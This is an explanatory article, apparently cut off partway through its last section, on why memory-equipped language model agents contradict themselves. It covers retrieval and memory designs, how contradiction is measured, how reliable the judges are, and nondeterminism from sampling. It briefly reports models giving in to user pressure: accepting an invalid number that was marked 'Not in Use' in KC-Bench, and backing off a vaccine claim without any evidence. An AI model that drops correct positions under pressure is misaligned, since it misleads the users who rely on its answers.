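# Why language model agents with persistent memory contradict themselves

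## How an agent with persistent memory produces an answer

A large language model is a program that continues the text it is given, one short piece (a token) at a time. Its output depends on its weights (the billions of numbers fixed by training), the text it has just received, and chance. An agent combines such a model with software that lets it carry out a task over several steps, for instance by searching files or running code. An agent with persistent memory also carries facts and earlier statements from one conversation to later ones. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot all have features that do this. Such agents still sometimes contradict what they said weeks before, without indicating that anything has changed.

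A session is one continuous conversation or task run. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces an answer: instructions, recent conversation, any memories the software has added, and the question. The memory store is a lasting record, stored outside the model's weights, that the agent writes to and reads from across sessions.

In an invented example used throughout, a project assistant helps a user plan a product launch. In session 3, it tells the user that the launch budget is 40,000 euros and advises against supplier B. In session 12, the user raises the budget to 55,000 euros. In session 30, the user asks about the budget and supplier B.

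### A model keeps nothing between sessions

By session 30, the model itself contains no record of session 3. Anthropic's developer documentation describes its main programming interface as "stateless", meaning that the developer's program sends the whole conversation again with each new message. Claude appears to remember what it wrote a minute ago because the program has just sent it the transcript. The interface also accepts assistant messages that Claude never wrote. A newer option, still in beta, stores the conversation on Anthropic's side so that the program only has to send new messages, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request.

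The word "memory" therefore covers several things. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes parametric memory, which training stores in the weights; contextual memory, which lasts as long as the current input; and external memory, which sits in documents or databases that software can search. The project assistant's record of the launch is external memory. The distinction also separates two kinds of forgetting. *AI amnesia* (Kumari, 2026), written for general readers, explains that a model can lose an old skill when further training changes its weights, and that this has little to do with a chatbot losing track of yesterday's conversation.

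*Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, a 2026 analysis of such systems, puts the role of the external store into one formula. Without its time indices, *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) has:

y ~ f_θ( φ(o, s) ⊕ ψ(M; q) )

Here o is what the agent currently observes, such as the user's question, and s is any other state the software keeps; φ turns the two into input for the model. M is the memory store, q is the query the software runs against it, and ψ(M; q) is what the query retrieves. ⊕ joins the two parts, often by placing one text after the other. The model f, with weights θ, then produces the answer y. The sign ~ means that y is drawn from a probability distribution, so the same input can give different answers. M appears only inside ψ, so if the query does not retrieve the advice on supplier B, that advice has no effect on the answer, even if it is still in the store.

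An agent could do without a separate memory system by sending every past session to the model each time. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the natural baseline and lists its limits. Histories that run over many sessions outgrow any fixed context, even though the largest contexts have grown from tens of thousands of tokens to over a million within two years. The computation needed to process the input grows with the square of its length. Models also often miss facts in the middle of a long input. Most systems therefore store the history outside the context and retrieve a small part of it.

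### Writing, retrieval and use

Omri and colleagues count seven steps between a conversation and a later answer, from ingestion to maintenance. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) uses three, which are enough to locate most errors. The agent writes the session history into the store, retrieves part of the store into the context, and uses the context to answer.

To write a session to memory, the software first divides it into units, which may be single turns, chunks of fixed length or the whole session. It can then store the units unchanged, as a raw log, or pass them to a language model that extracts short statements of fact ("the launch budget is 40,000 euros") or keeps a running summary. A raw log keeps every word, but a badly placed division can put the advice against supplier B in one chunk and the reasons for it in the next. Extraction and summary lose more, because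 the system has to decide what to keep before it knows what the user will ask. Zhu and colleagues call this a "write-before-query barrier". An extractor in session 3 might well keep the rejection of supplier B and drop the reasons. That is sensible at the time, but the agent will need those reasons if the user asks in session 30 whether the objection still applies.

The second stage, retrieval, selects a few entries from the store and puts them in the context. It usually uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. A separate, smaller model computes them so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) calls the vector database, which stores and searches these lists, the dominant form of external memory, and describes the approach as treating memory as a geometric problem.

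Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A-MEM*, set out the procedure step by step. The software computes an embedding for every entry when it writes the entry, and another for the question when the question arrives. It then compares the question with each entry by cosine similarity:

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two lists' corresponding numbers, and the denominator divides out their lengths as vectors. A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. The software then ranks all entries and takes the k highest, which is why the method is called top-k retrieval. Xu and colleagues mostly set k to 10.

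Real embeddings run to hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the question "What is the launch budget?" has the embedding (3, 4). The store holds the budget statement from session 3 at (4, 3), the increase from session 12 at (0, 5) and the advice on supplier B at (5, 0). All four lists have length 5, so each similarity is the sum of products divided by 25:

| Entry | Sum of products | Similarity | Rank |
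|---|---|---|---|
| Budget is 40,000 (session 3) | 12 + 12 = 24 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Budget raised to 55,000 (session 12) | 0 + 20 = 20 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Advice against supplier B (session 3) | 15 + 0 = 15 | 0.60 | 3 |

With k = 2, the model receives both budget entries but not the supplier entry. With k = 1, it receives only the old budget entry. An entry's date and truth don't affect the calculation unless the designers add a rule for them. If k is fixed, the software returns the k closest matches even when nothing in the store is relevant.

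Other systems match words instead of embeddings, follow links between entries, or apply a minimum similarity. In the systems that Omri and colleagues class as agentic, search is a tool that the language model can call, so the model's output determines whether a search runs and what words it uses. The agent can therefore miss a relevant entry because the model never searched, which better ranking cannot fix.

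In the last stage, the model reads the context and generates the answer. If the context gives the budget as both 40,000 and 55,000, the model has to work out from dates or wording which figure is current. It may also overlook or misread an entry, so even a complete and correct context doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The answer then becomes part of the session history, and the agent may write it to the store. If the assistant wrongly gives the budget as 40,000 in session 30, a search in session 31 may also find that statement, with a recent date.

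### The main designs

The simplest external store is a searchable collection of raw passages. Software cuts the history into chunks and indexes them by words or by embeddings, without using a language model to write to the store. Omri and colleagues classify such systems as "flat" retrieval. Passages are added but never removed, so after session 12 the store contains both the passage with the old budget and the passage with the new one, and nothing marks the old one as superseded.

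An agent can instead keep a notes file, a short text about the user and the project that the software places in full in the context of every session. Zhu and colleagues point out that this kind of memory has no retrieval step, so a poor ranking cannot keep an entry out of the context. The difficulty is in writing the file, because it has to stay short and something must be removed when it fills up. Letta, an agent framework, combines the two approaches by keeping a compact core memory separate from a larger archive, and the model reads and writes through tool calls.

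When an agent's memory is a store of extracted facts, a language model maintains it. Mem0, a widely discussed example, works in two phases (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025). First, a model receives the latest pair of messages (usually one from the user and one from the assistant), a summary of the conversation so far and, in the paper's configuration, the ten messages before the pair. It then extracts the facts worth keeping. In the second phase, the software finds the ten stored entries most similar to each new fact and shows them to the model, which picks one of four operations. ADD creates a new entry, UPDATE extends an existing one, DELETE removes an entry that the new fact contradicts, and NOOP leaves the store unchanged.

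When the budget increases in session 12, the extractor should produce "the launch budget is 55,000 euros", the lookup should find the entry with 40,000, and the model should retire that entry. Writing the new budget correctly therefore depends on retrieval. If the old entry is not among the ten that the lookup returns, the model gets no conflicting entry and will probably choose ADD, which leaves two budgets in the store. A variant of Mem0 stores facts as a graph of entities and relations. It marks an outdated relation as invalid without erasing it, so the agent can still answer questions about the past.

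A-Mem, a system by Xu and colleagues, gives the model more freedom to rework the store. Each note contains the original text, a time stamp, keywords, tags, a description of the context, an embedding and links to related notes. A language model writes the keywords, tags and description, and the embedding encodes these along with the original text. The way the model describes the advice on supplier B in session 3 therefore affects whether a search finds that advice in session 30. When a new note arrives, the model also reads the note's nearest neighbours and may rewrite their descriptions, keywords and tags.

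After session 12, the three designs leave the project assistant with rather different material:

| Design | What the store holds on the budget | How it reaches the context |
|---|---|---|
| Raw passages | Both figures, each in its original wording | The k most similar passages |
| Notes file | One figure if the agent replaced the line, two if it added one | The whole file, without a search |
| Extracted facts | One figure or two, depending on the operation the model chose | The k most similar facts |

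### Memory in current assistants

Commercial assistants combine these designs. ChatGPT's memory began as a list. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT created the "saved memories" of April 2024 only during a conversation and only on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which writes memories based on past chats. In June 2026 it began to roll out a new memory system built on that process. Users can read and correct a summary of these memories, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit things ChatGPT can use, that memory does not retain every detail, and that ChatGPT does not search the history for every response.

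Claude can draw on past chats in two ways. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a search that retrieves material from old chats and appears in the conversation as a tool call, and a memory that Claude saves by topic while the user chats. In Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, from August 2026, the topics are short files that the user can open and edit. An older version of the memory, which some enterprise customers still have, is closer to the pure notes file. Claude updates a summary every 24 hours, and every new conversation outside a project receives it.

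According to Microsoft, Microsoft 365 Copilot draws on memories it saves automatically, inferences from the chat history and the user's own instructions. Copilot also merges related memories and updates outdated ones, according to Microsoft's page on managing memories. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains that Gemini can use facts the user enters or asks it to remember, with the option of consulting past chats as well. Google says Gemini analyses each prompt to determine whether any of this information is relevant.

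Help pages like these tell users which settings exist, but not how memory entries are ranked or how many a search returns, so outsiders can only partly match a product to a research design. Their examples of what memory keeps include preferences, projects, working style, and the people in the user's life, which suggest that it mostly stores facts about the user. The pages don't list the assistant's own earlier advice as a category, though a search of past chats may recover it. In the example, such a memory seems more likely to keep the budget than the warning about supplier B.

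### The question in session 30

A good reply in session 30 gives the budget as 55,000 euros and either repeats the advice against supplier B or openly withdraws it and says why. The reply can go wrong at each stage. In writing, the assistant may have stored the budget in session 3 but not the advice, or added the new figure in session 12 without retiring the old one. A forgetting rule or a later rewrite of the notes may also have removed what it stored. In retrieval, the question may resemble the old budget entry more closely than the new one, or the budget entries may fill the available places and leave the advice out of the context. If the model is then asked about supplier B with no trace of its earlier view, it will form a new one and may recommend the supplier. In use, the model may have both figures in its context and pick the wrong one, or read its old advice and still answer differently,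 because the user phrased the question hopefully or because generation involves chance. The user sees only the reply, so they can't tell whether "The budget is 40,000 euros" appeared because the increase was never stored, because it was stored but not retrieved, or because it was retrieved but the model used the older figure.

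## What counts as self-contradiction, and how it is measured

An agent contradicts itself when it asserts something incompatible with what it said earlier, without acknowledging the change. If the assistant gives the budget as 40,000 euros in session 30, it makes a mistake, but whether it also contradicts itself depends on what it said before.

Two statements form a self-contradiction only if they come from the same speaker, refer to the same matter at the same time, and can't both be true. "Supplier B is slow" and "supplier B is expensive" are different objections, but both can be true. If the assistant openly takes back what it said, it has changed its position without contradicting itself.

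Other papers define self-contradiction differently. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) calls a system self-consistent if no two of its statements contradict each other, so even an open correction would count against it. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023) covers only contradictory sentences that a model generates within the same context, which excludes a conflict between session 3 and session 30. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models as judges of conversations, has the closest definition to the one used here. It counts a later turn as flawed if it contradicts an earlier correct claim by shifting a qualifier or reframing the claim, but not if the assistant flags a genuine change of position. The definition used here doesn't require the earlier claim to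 be correct, because an agent that first gives a wrong figure and later silently gives the right one has also contradicted itself.

### Replies that look similar

None of these replies in session 30 is a self-contradiction, although a careless test could count most of them as one:

| What the assistant does in session 30 | What it is |
|---|---|
| Gives a wrong launch date, having never given one before | Factual error |
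| Replies that it has no record of its advice on supplier B | Admitted forgetting |
| Withdraws its advice against supplier B because of new delivery figures | Open revision |
| Tells the user that the budget is 55,000, not 60,000 as the user has just claimed | Contradiction of the user |
| Repeats its advice against supplier B, then places an order with supplier B | Mismatch between words and actions |

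If the agent admits it has forgotten its earlier advice, that is still a memory failure, and the user may find it as annoying as a contradiction. But it is not a self-contradiction, because the agent says nothing about supplier B that could conflict with that advice.

A case in *KC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that receive conflicting information, could fit either of two rows. A database returned a valid contact number and an old one marked "Not in Use". Some models correctly concluded that the old number had expired. A simulated user then insisted on using it, and models such as GPT-5.1 complied and passed the invalid number to another program. If a model says that it now accepts the number, it has acknowledged its change of position, though it has no good reason for the change. If it only uses the number, its action conflicts with its words.

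### Hard cases

The launch budget changed, so "the budget is 40,000" in session 3 and "the budget is 55,000" in session 30 are compatible because they refer to different times, even if the assistant never mentions the increase. If the assistant instead answers 40,000 in session 30, it contradicts itself if it confirmed the new figure in session 12. If only the user stated the new figure, the assistant's two statements agree, and its error is repeating outdated information.

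Rewording a question can add a presupposition. In session 3 the user asks, "Is supplier B good enough?" and the assistant answers no. In session 30 the user asks, "Now that supplier B has fixed its delivery problems, should we use it?" and the assistant answers yes. The second question adds a premise, and the yes may depend on it. To find out, a tester has to ask again without that premise.

Whether two sentences conflict can depend on their context. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) has models write an explanation that would make two apparently contradictory statements compatible, then has a judge model label the pair again with the explanation included. Context can also expose a conflict. In *VISTA*, a method for checking the claims in a dialogue, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) give the example of an assistant that says in one turn that its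 brother lives out of town and in another that he lives in the city. The two sentences could be about different brothers, but the dialogue makes it clear that there is only one.

The third case is an opinion given in a role. If a user rehearses a negotiation by asking the assistant to play supplier B's sales representative, "supplier B is your best choice" is part of the rehearsal, not the assistant's advice. But an extractor might store the sentence in persistent memory without recording that it came from a rehearsal. If the assistant later repeats it as advice, that is a self-contradiction.

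The last hard case is whether a product is still the same speaker after a company replaces the model behind it but keeps the name and the user's memories. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) addresses the general question of whether an AI system remains the same interlocutor over time. It proposes five necessary conditions: memory for what matters, persistent goals, lasting self-correction, stability of style and positions, and continuity of role. The fourth requires a system to keep its positions on facts and values, or to revise them explicitly and give reasons. The fifth requires it to announce a change of role. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

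These conditions usefully describe a reliable assistant, but they can't determine who the speaker is when counting contradictions. If a speaker had to keep its positions to remain the same speaker, an assistant that reversed its position would become a different speaker and could never contradict itself. The test for "same speaker" therefore can't depend on what the speaker says. A practical choice is to treat the speaker as the assistant the user meets, meaning the model, software and memory store that a company offers under one name. A legal case that Natangelo discusses is consistent with this choice, although it concerned liability. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its website chatbot's wrong information about a bereavement discount, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

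On this reading, an agent contradicts itself when a new model reverses the old model's advice on supplier B without saying so. Finding the cause still requires knowing which model gave each answer, because otherwise a model replacement can look like a memory fault.

### Drift and revision

A change of position is revision if it responds to evidence and drift if it happens without any. In Natangelo's example of drift, an assistant states that vaccines do not cause autism. Three turns later the user objects without offering evidence, and the assistant replies that the user may be right and that there are debates.

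Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, built a benchmark around this distinction, but for the beliefs of users rather than the agent's own. It contains 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 sessions. In some sessions the user receives new evidence. In others there is none, and the conversation is set up to tempt the model into seeing or encouraging a change. The tested models estimated the user's position on several scales from −1 to 1, and one of the four metrics, the Evidence Sensitivity Index, uses those estimates as follows:

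ESI = (share of evidence sessions in which the estimate moves) − (share of no-evidence sessions in which it moves)

A movement counts if it is larger than 0.15. With five earlier sessions retrieved into the context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored +0.63 and GPT-4o scored +0.42. Both models date from 2024, so these scores describe older systems.

The benchmark's conclusions about drift warrant some caution. Myakala and colleagues report that retrieval raised models' accuracy in tracking real revisions by 0.09 on average, but raised their resistance to drift by only 0.02 (averaging the individual scores gives a gain nearer 0.01). The drift score compares the direction in which the model's estimate moves with the direction in which the user's annotated belief moves. If the user's belief does not move, the model gets full marks whatever it estimates. The models also read finished transcripts, so the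 experiment couldn't show whether they influence anyone.

The index itself carries over well to an agent's own statements. A tester could ask the agent about supplier B in ten cases with relevant new evidence and in ten where the user only insists. If the answer changes in eight of the first ten and three of the second, the index is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. An agent scores 0 if it always changes its answer or never does.

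### Asking again and comparing the answers

The most direct way to measure self-contradiction is to ask a question in several sessions, with the same wording each time, and compare the answers. Paraphrasing alone can change a model's answer. The tester should also use a copy of the agent for each test. Otherwise the agent may store its answer to the first test and read it back during the second.

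Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, give a general formula for n answers y₁ to yₙ:

consistency = [1 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ f(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

The function f compares two answers and gives 1 if they agree in meaning, 0 if they don't, or a value in between for partial agreement. The formula averages these scores over all pairs. If f instead gives 1 for contradictory answers, the same formula gives the average share of contradictory pairs.

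Consistency and the contradictory share do not have to add up to 1. Suppose the assistant answers the question "Should we use supplier B?" four times with "no", "no", "yes" and "I don't know". Of the six pairs of answers, one agrees, two contradict each other, and the three that include "I don't know" do neither. Consistency is 1/6 and the contradictory share is 2/6. Counting every pair that doesn't agree as a contradiction would raise the contradictory share to 5/6.

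The average also does not reflect the order of the answers. "No, no, yes, yes" and "no, yes, no, yes" both have four contradictory pairs out of six, but the first agent changed its answer once and the second three times. A single lasting change might come from something the agent wrote to memory. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies one such case, in which an agent stores a user's claim and carries it into later sessions. Repeated switching looks more like chance or unstable retrieval. Reporting the number of changes between neighbouring sessions alongside the share of contradictory pairs would help distinguish these patterns. The tester has to exclude from both measures any pairs in which the fact itself changed or the agent openly revised its answer.

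### How reliable the judges are

A person or a program has to judge whether two answers conflict. People miss many contradictions in long texts. In *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) planted contradictions in synthetic legal documents, and human reviewers noticed them in only 43% of cases.

Contradictions can be detected cheaply and automatically with an entailment model, a classifier that labels one sentence as following from another, contradicting it, or neither. According to Mantravadi and colleagues, such models are fast but brittle, can rely on spurious correlations and often miss nuance. Large language models reason better but cost more to run, so their system uses GPT-4o only for pairs of statements that the entailment model labels contradictory or labels with low confidence, and has it judge whether both statements can be true. Raj and colleagues found that an entailment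 model's contradiction label correlated only weakly with human judgements (−0.28, against 0.70 for the entailment label). Part of that gap is expected, because their volunteers judged whether two answers were equivalent, and answers can differ without conflicting.

Newer language model judges detect contradictions more accurately when they are given the whole conversation. Lewis and colleagues used 500 dialogues, half of which contained a turn that contradicted an earlier turn by the same speaker. GPT-5 classified 89.4% of the dialogues correctly and detected 86.8% of the contradictions. When GPT-5 was used in their claim-checking method, which by default omits the full dialogue at the checking stage, it detected only 15.2%. Adding the dialogue raised that to 86.4%. The small Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, detected 94.4% as a plain judge, but only because it labeled nearly every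 dialogue contradictory, including roughly 219 of the 250 clean ones.

Even GPT-5's result would be misleading if contradictions were rare. Its figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 20 of the 250 clean dialogues, or 8%. Suppose a tester compares 1,000 pairs of answers, of which 50 are contradictory, and the judge performs equally well on them. It would find about 43 of the 50 and also flag 76 of the 950 clean pairs. The measured rate would be about 12% instead of 5%, and most of the flags would be wrong. If the tester knows the judge's error rates, they can correct for this:

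true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.119 − 0.08) / (0.868 − 0.08), or about 0.05. The error rates have to come from a hand-checked sample of the agent's own answers, since they may differ a good deal from the rates on other dialogues.

Measurements of self-contradiction also depend on which model is the judge. Tang and colleagues had 21 models compare pairs of conversations, one of which contained a planted flaw. A judge got credit only if it identified the worse conversation, the turn where the flaw occurred and the type of flaw. The weakest judges often labelled self-contradictions as evasion. GPT-5.5, which had generated the conversations, ranked second. When Claude Opus 4.7 generated them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. It is therefore safer not to let a model judge its own answers.

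Judges are least reliable on fine distinctions, and so are people. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classifies what happens to a model's claim after a user disagrees with it. Its judge and a human agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and two humans reached only 0.54. On the cases where both humans agreed, the judge matched them 44.9% of the time with four labels, but 85.2% of the time when it only had to decide whether the model kept or dropped its claim. The two-way choice is therefore the more reliable measure of self-contradiction. A person probably needs to judge whether the agent acknowledged the change properly or only partly.

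### What memory benchmarks can show

Most benchmarks of agent memory do not measure self-contradiction. LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two of the best known, test agents with questions about a long conversation history and score each answer against an answer key. The LoCoMo judge prompt printed in *EnSIMem* (2026) includes the question, the correct answer and the agent's answer, but nothing the agent said earlier. It also instructs the judge to be generous and accept a longer answer that touches on the same topic as the correct one, so two answers that conflict in detail could both pass.

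Grading an answer against an answer key is easier than judging whether an agent has contradicted itself. In *EvalMem* (2026), GPT-5 mini agreed with human graders on 96.7% of 120 answers. In *A-TMA* (2026), a Llama judge agreed with a human on 93 of 100 answers when the only labels were acceptable and not acceptable, and on 80 when "partially correct" was a separate label. Answer keys also contain mistakes. *LazyMem* (2026) identifies errors in the key for 19 of 314 LoCoMo questions, and *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) cites an estimated error rate of about 6.4% for LoCoMo's key.

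Benchmark scores can still give some evidence of contradiction if the same agent answers the same questions at two points in time and the correct answers stay the same. AgingBench, which tests agents over many sessions, reports falls in accuracy of this kind. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 questions right in an early session and 50 right in a later one. At least 30 answers must have gone from right to not right, because the number of right answers fell by 30. At most 50 can have done so, because only 50 answers were not right in the later session.

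An agent that fails a question it once got right has not necessarily contradicted itself, because it may have said that it didn't know. Suppose it did so in 20 of the 50 later failures. That leaves 30 wrong assertions, so between 10 and 30 questions went from a right assertion to a wrong one. Testers also have to exclude technical failures. In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026), a score of zero can mean a wrong answer, a badly formatted verdict from the judge or a failed request. Some questions also have no answer in the history. According to *ATANT v1.1* (2026), the right response to 446 of LoCoMo's questions is to refuse, and 444 of those have an empty answer key, so testers need to handle such questions separately.

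The bound also leaves out questions that the agent got wrong the first time. The agent contradicts itself on these too if it later gives the right answer, or a different wrong one, without acknowledging the change. If the agent in the example answered every question in both sessions, it could have contradicted itself on 30 to 70 of the 100 questions. An agent with 50% accuracy in both sessions could have contradicted itself on none of the questions or all of them, and only comparing its individual answers can narrow that range.

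Small falls in accuracy may be random variation. When *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of outdated memories, repeated the same small sets of questions five times, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points. A fall of 3 points on a set of that size could therefore be chance, though a fall of 30 points is far larger than this variation.

### Consistency and truth

When an agent contradicts itself about a fact, at least one of its statements is wrong. The contradiction doesn't show which one, and both may be wrong. Agreement between statements doesn't prove that they are right. An assistant that gives the budget as 40,000 euros in every session after session 12 is consistent but wrong every time. Raj and colleagues found no correlation between the consistency of models' answers and their accuracy, though they tested much older models on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

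Here, "self-consistency" means the degree to which a model's answers to the same question agree across occasions, wordings and contexts. In 2022 Wang and colleagues used the same term for a decoding method in which the model works through a question several times and the software returns the most common final answer. Voting in this way can make answers more stable, but it doesn't measure whether they agree across sessions. For agents that use tools, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) finds that majority voting adds at most 2 percentage points of accuracy. Voting also can't correct an error that all the runs share. If retrieval places only the old budget in the context, five runs will probably all answer 40,000.

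## Sampling and wording: different answers from a model without memory

An assistant can contradict itself even if it has no memory store. Suppose a user describes supplier B's delivery record in session 3 and asks whether to use the supplier, then gives the same description and asks again in session 30. The model has all the facts both times, so it doesn't need memory to answer. It may still say no the first time and yes the second, because its answers involve chance and the user may have worded the question differently.

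### The chance that two answers disagree

At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to these probabilities. Every complete reply therefore has a probability. Adding the probabilities of all replies that mean the same thing gives a probability for each answer, say 0.8 for "avoid supplier B" and 0.2 for "use supplier B".

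Two independent replies both give answer i with probability pᵢ × pᵢ. The sum over all answers is the chance that the replies agree, so the chance that they disagree is:

disagreement with the same wording = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

For (0.8, 0.2) this gives 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32. An assistant that answers against supplier B 80% of the time will give different answers in about a third of pairs of sessions. Over ten sessions, it has about an 11% chance of giving the same answer every time.

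A different wording can change the probabilities. If they are pᵢ for one wording and qᵢ for the other, the same reasoning gives:

disagreement between two wordings = 1 − Σ pᵢqᵢ

For (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6) this is 1 − (0.32 + 0.12) = 0.56. Some of that is chance, because two answers to the same wording also differ, at rates of 0.32 and 0.48. These average 0.40, and the remaining 0.16 comes from the change in wording. A tester has to ask each wording several times to separate the effect of wording from chance.

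Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At temperature 0 it simply takes the likeliest token every time. If the answer is a single token, such as yes or no, the example works out as follows:

| Temperature | Same wording twice, (0.8, 0.2) | Two wordings, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6) |
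|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

At temperature 0, the model always gives its most likely answer, so identical prompts get the same answer. But the most likely answer differs between the two wordings, so the model's answers to them now differ every time. If both wordings had the same most likely answer, temperature 0 would have removed that disagreement too.

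The formulas give the rate of disagreement, not of contradiction, so a "no" followed by "I don't know" also counts.

### Identical questions to current systems

Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, measured how much commercial systems' answers vary when the prompt stays the same. In July 2026 they sent each of 200 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times for Germany and 50 times for the United States. The prompts were of a kind usually answered with a list. Two answers from the same system to the same prompt had different first items 32% of the time (the match with the example above is a coincidence).

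Some of this variation comes from the systems' web searches rather than the model, and the experiment couldn't separate the effects of retrieval and generation. Even when two ChatGPT answers used the same search query and cited the same sites, however, their lists averaged only 0.82 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Lists in different orders don't always contradict each other, since several items may be equally good. But if the user asks which supplier to choose, a different first name is in effect different advice. Answers to objective questions were clearly more stable than answers to subjective ones, so the project assistant's opinion of supplier B will probably vary more than its statement of the budget.

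The newest models differ widely in how consistently they solve engineering problems across repeated runs. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems of one difficulty level in each of three runs. GPT-6 Sol solved 24 of them at least once but only 16 every time. The same paper also tested whether models reject flawed problems, and Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 in three runs, then 12 in a later one.

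Sampling alone probably doesn't explain the last figure. If the model rejected 26 of 30 on average and each answer was an independent draw, the count would usually fall between about 22 and 30. Something else may have changed, such as the version of the model the provider was running. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes an apparent case. In its daily test, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, as January 2026 on most days but as August 2026 on six days in September. On those six days its comments were about 16% longer and it gave hypothetical reforms an average score of 3.41 instead of 3.67. Users of the chat interface received no notice of any change.

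### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers

On real servers, an unchanged model at temperature 0 often gives different outputs for the same prompt, though in theory the output should always be the same. The main explanation is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model performs an enormous number of such sums for each token.

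A server also processes requests from several users together in a batch. To run fast, the software splits up its sums differently depending on the batch size, which changes the order of the additions. The number of other people using the service at that moment therefore slightly changes the probabilities the model computes. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different text.

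Thinking Machines found that a model generating text gives exactly the same result each time it processes the same batch of requests. A user's answers can still vary because the user can't control which other requests are in the batch. Many engineers had blamed the variation on parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but the identical results for identical batches rule this out.

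To measure the effect, the company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After engineers fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 replies were identical. But in a separate speed test, the best version of this fix took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

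Queens is part of New York City, so the replies differed at that point without contradicting each other. Rounding is likely to reverse a direct answer only when the model is almost undecided. A model that reasons at length before answering may be more easily affected, because a small early difference can change the reasoning that follows, but the Feynman test did not include a reasoning phase.

### Early experiments on wording

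Research on wording began with simpler models. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact and had models fill in the blank. A consistent model should name the same television network for "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ...". BERT and related models gave the same answer for only 50% to 61% of the pairs of patterns, even though they chose from a restricted list of candidates.

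Formatting can matter too. According to *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that trivial changes to a prompt's format could move accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Sclar's group also introduced FormatSpread, which *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) describes as a way to measure sensitivity to features of the prompt that should be irrelevant.

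Questions with more than one right answer are a harder test, because knowing the facts doesn't settle which answer to give. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) used short number sequences that several rules could have produced. For example, the sequence 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 under one permitted rule and with 15 under another. The model gave the next number in one prompt and the rule in a separate prompt. The answers were consistent if the rule produced the number.

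At temperature 0, consistency averaged 67% for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4. Picking at random among the valid answers would have given between 8.5% and 15%. The models therefore had fairly stable preferences, and those of the more capable models were more stable.

Bartsch and colleagues also examined the probabilities behind these choices for text-davinci-003, the only model in the experiment whose interface revealed them. When it predicted the next number, it almost always gave the other correct numbers higher probabilities than any incorrect one. A higher temperature or a change in the prompt could therefore have led it to choose one of the other correct numbers. All of these models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

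### Stable accuracy with changing answers

Faghih and colleagues studied rewording in the most detail. They tested 13 models on two benchmarks of factual questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two of mathematical problems, GSM8K and MATH-500. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, three models from the Llama and Qwen 2.5 families, and six sizes of Qwen 3.

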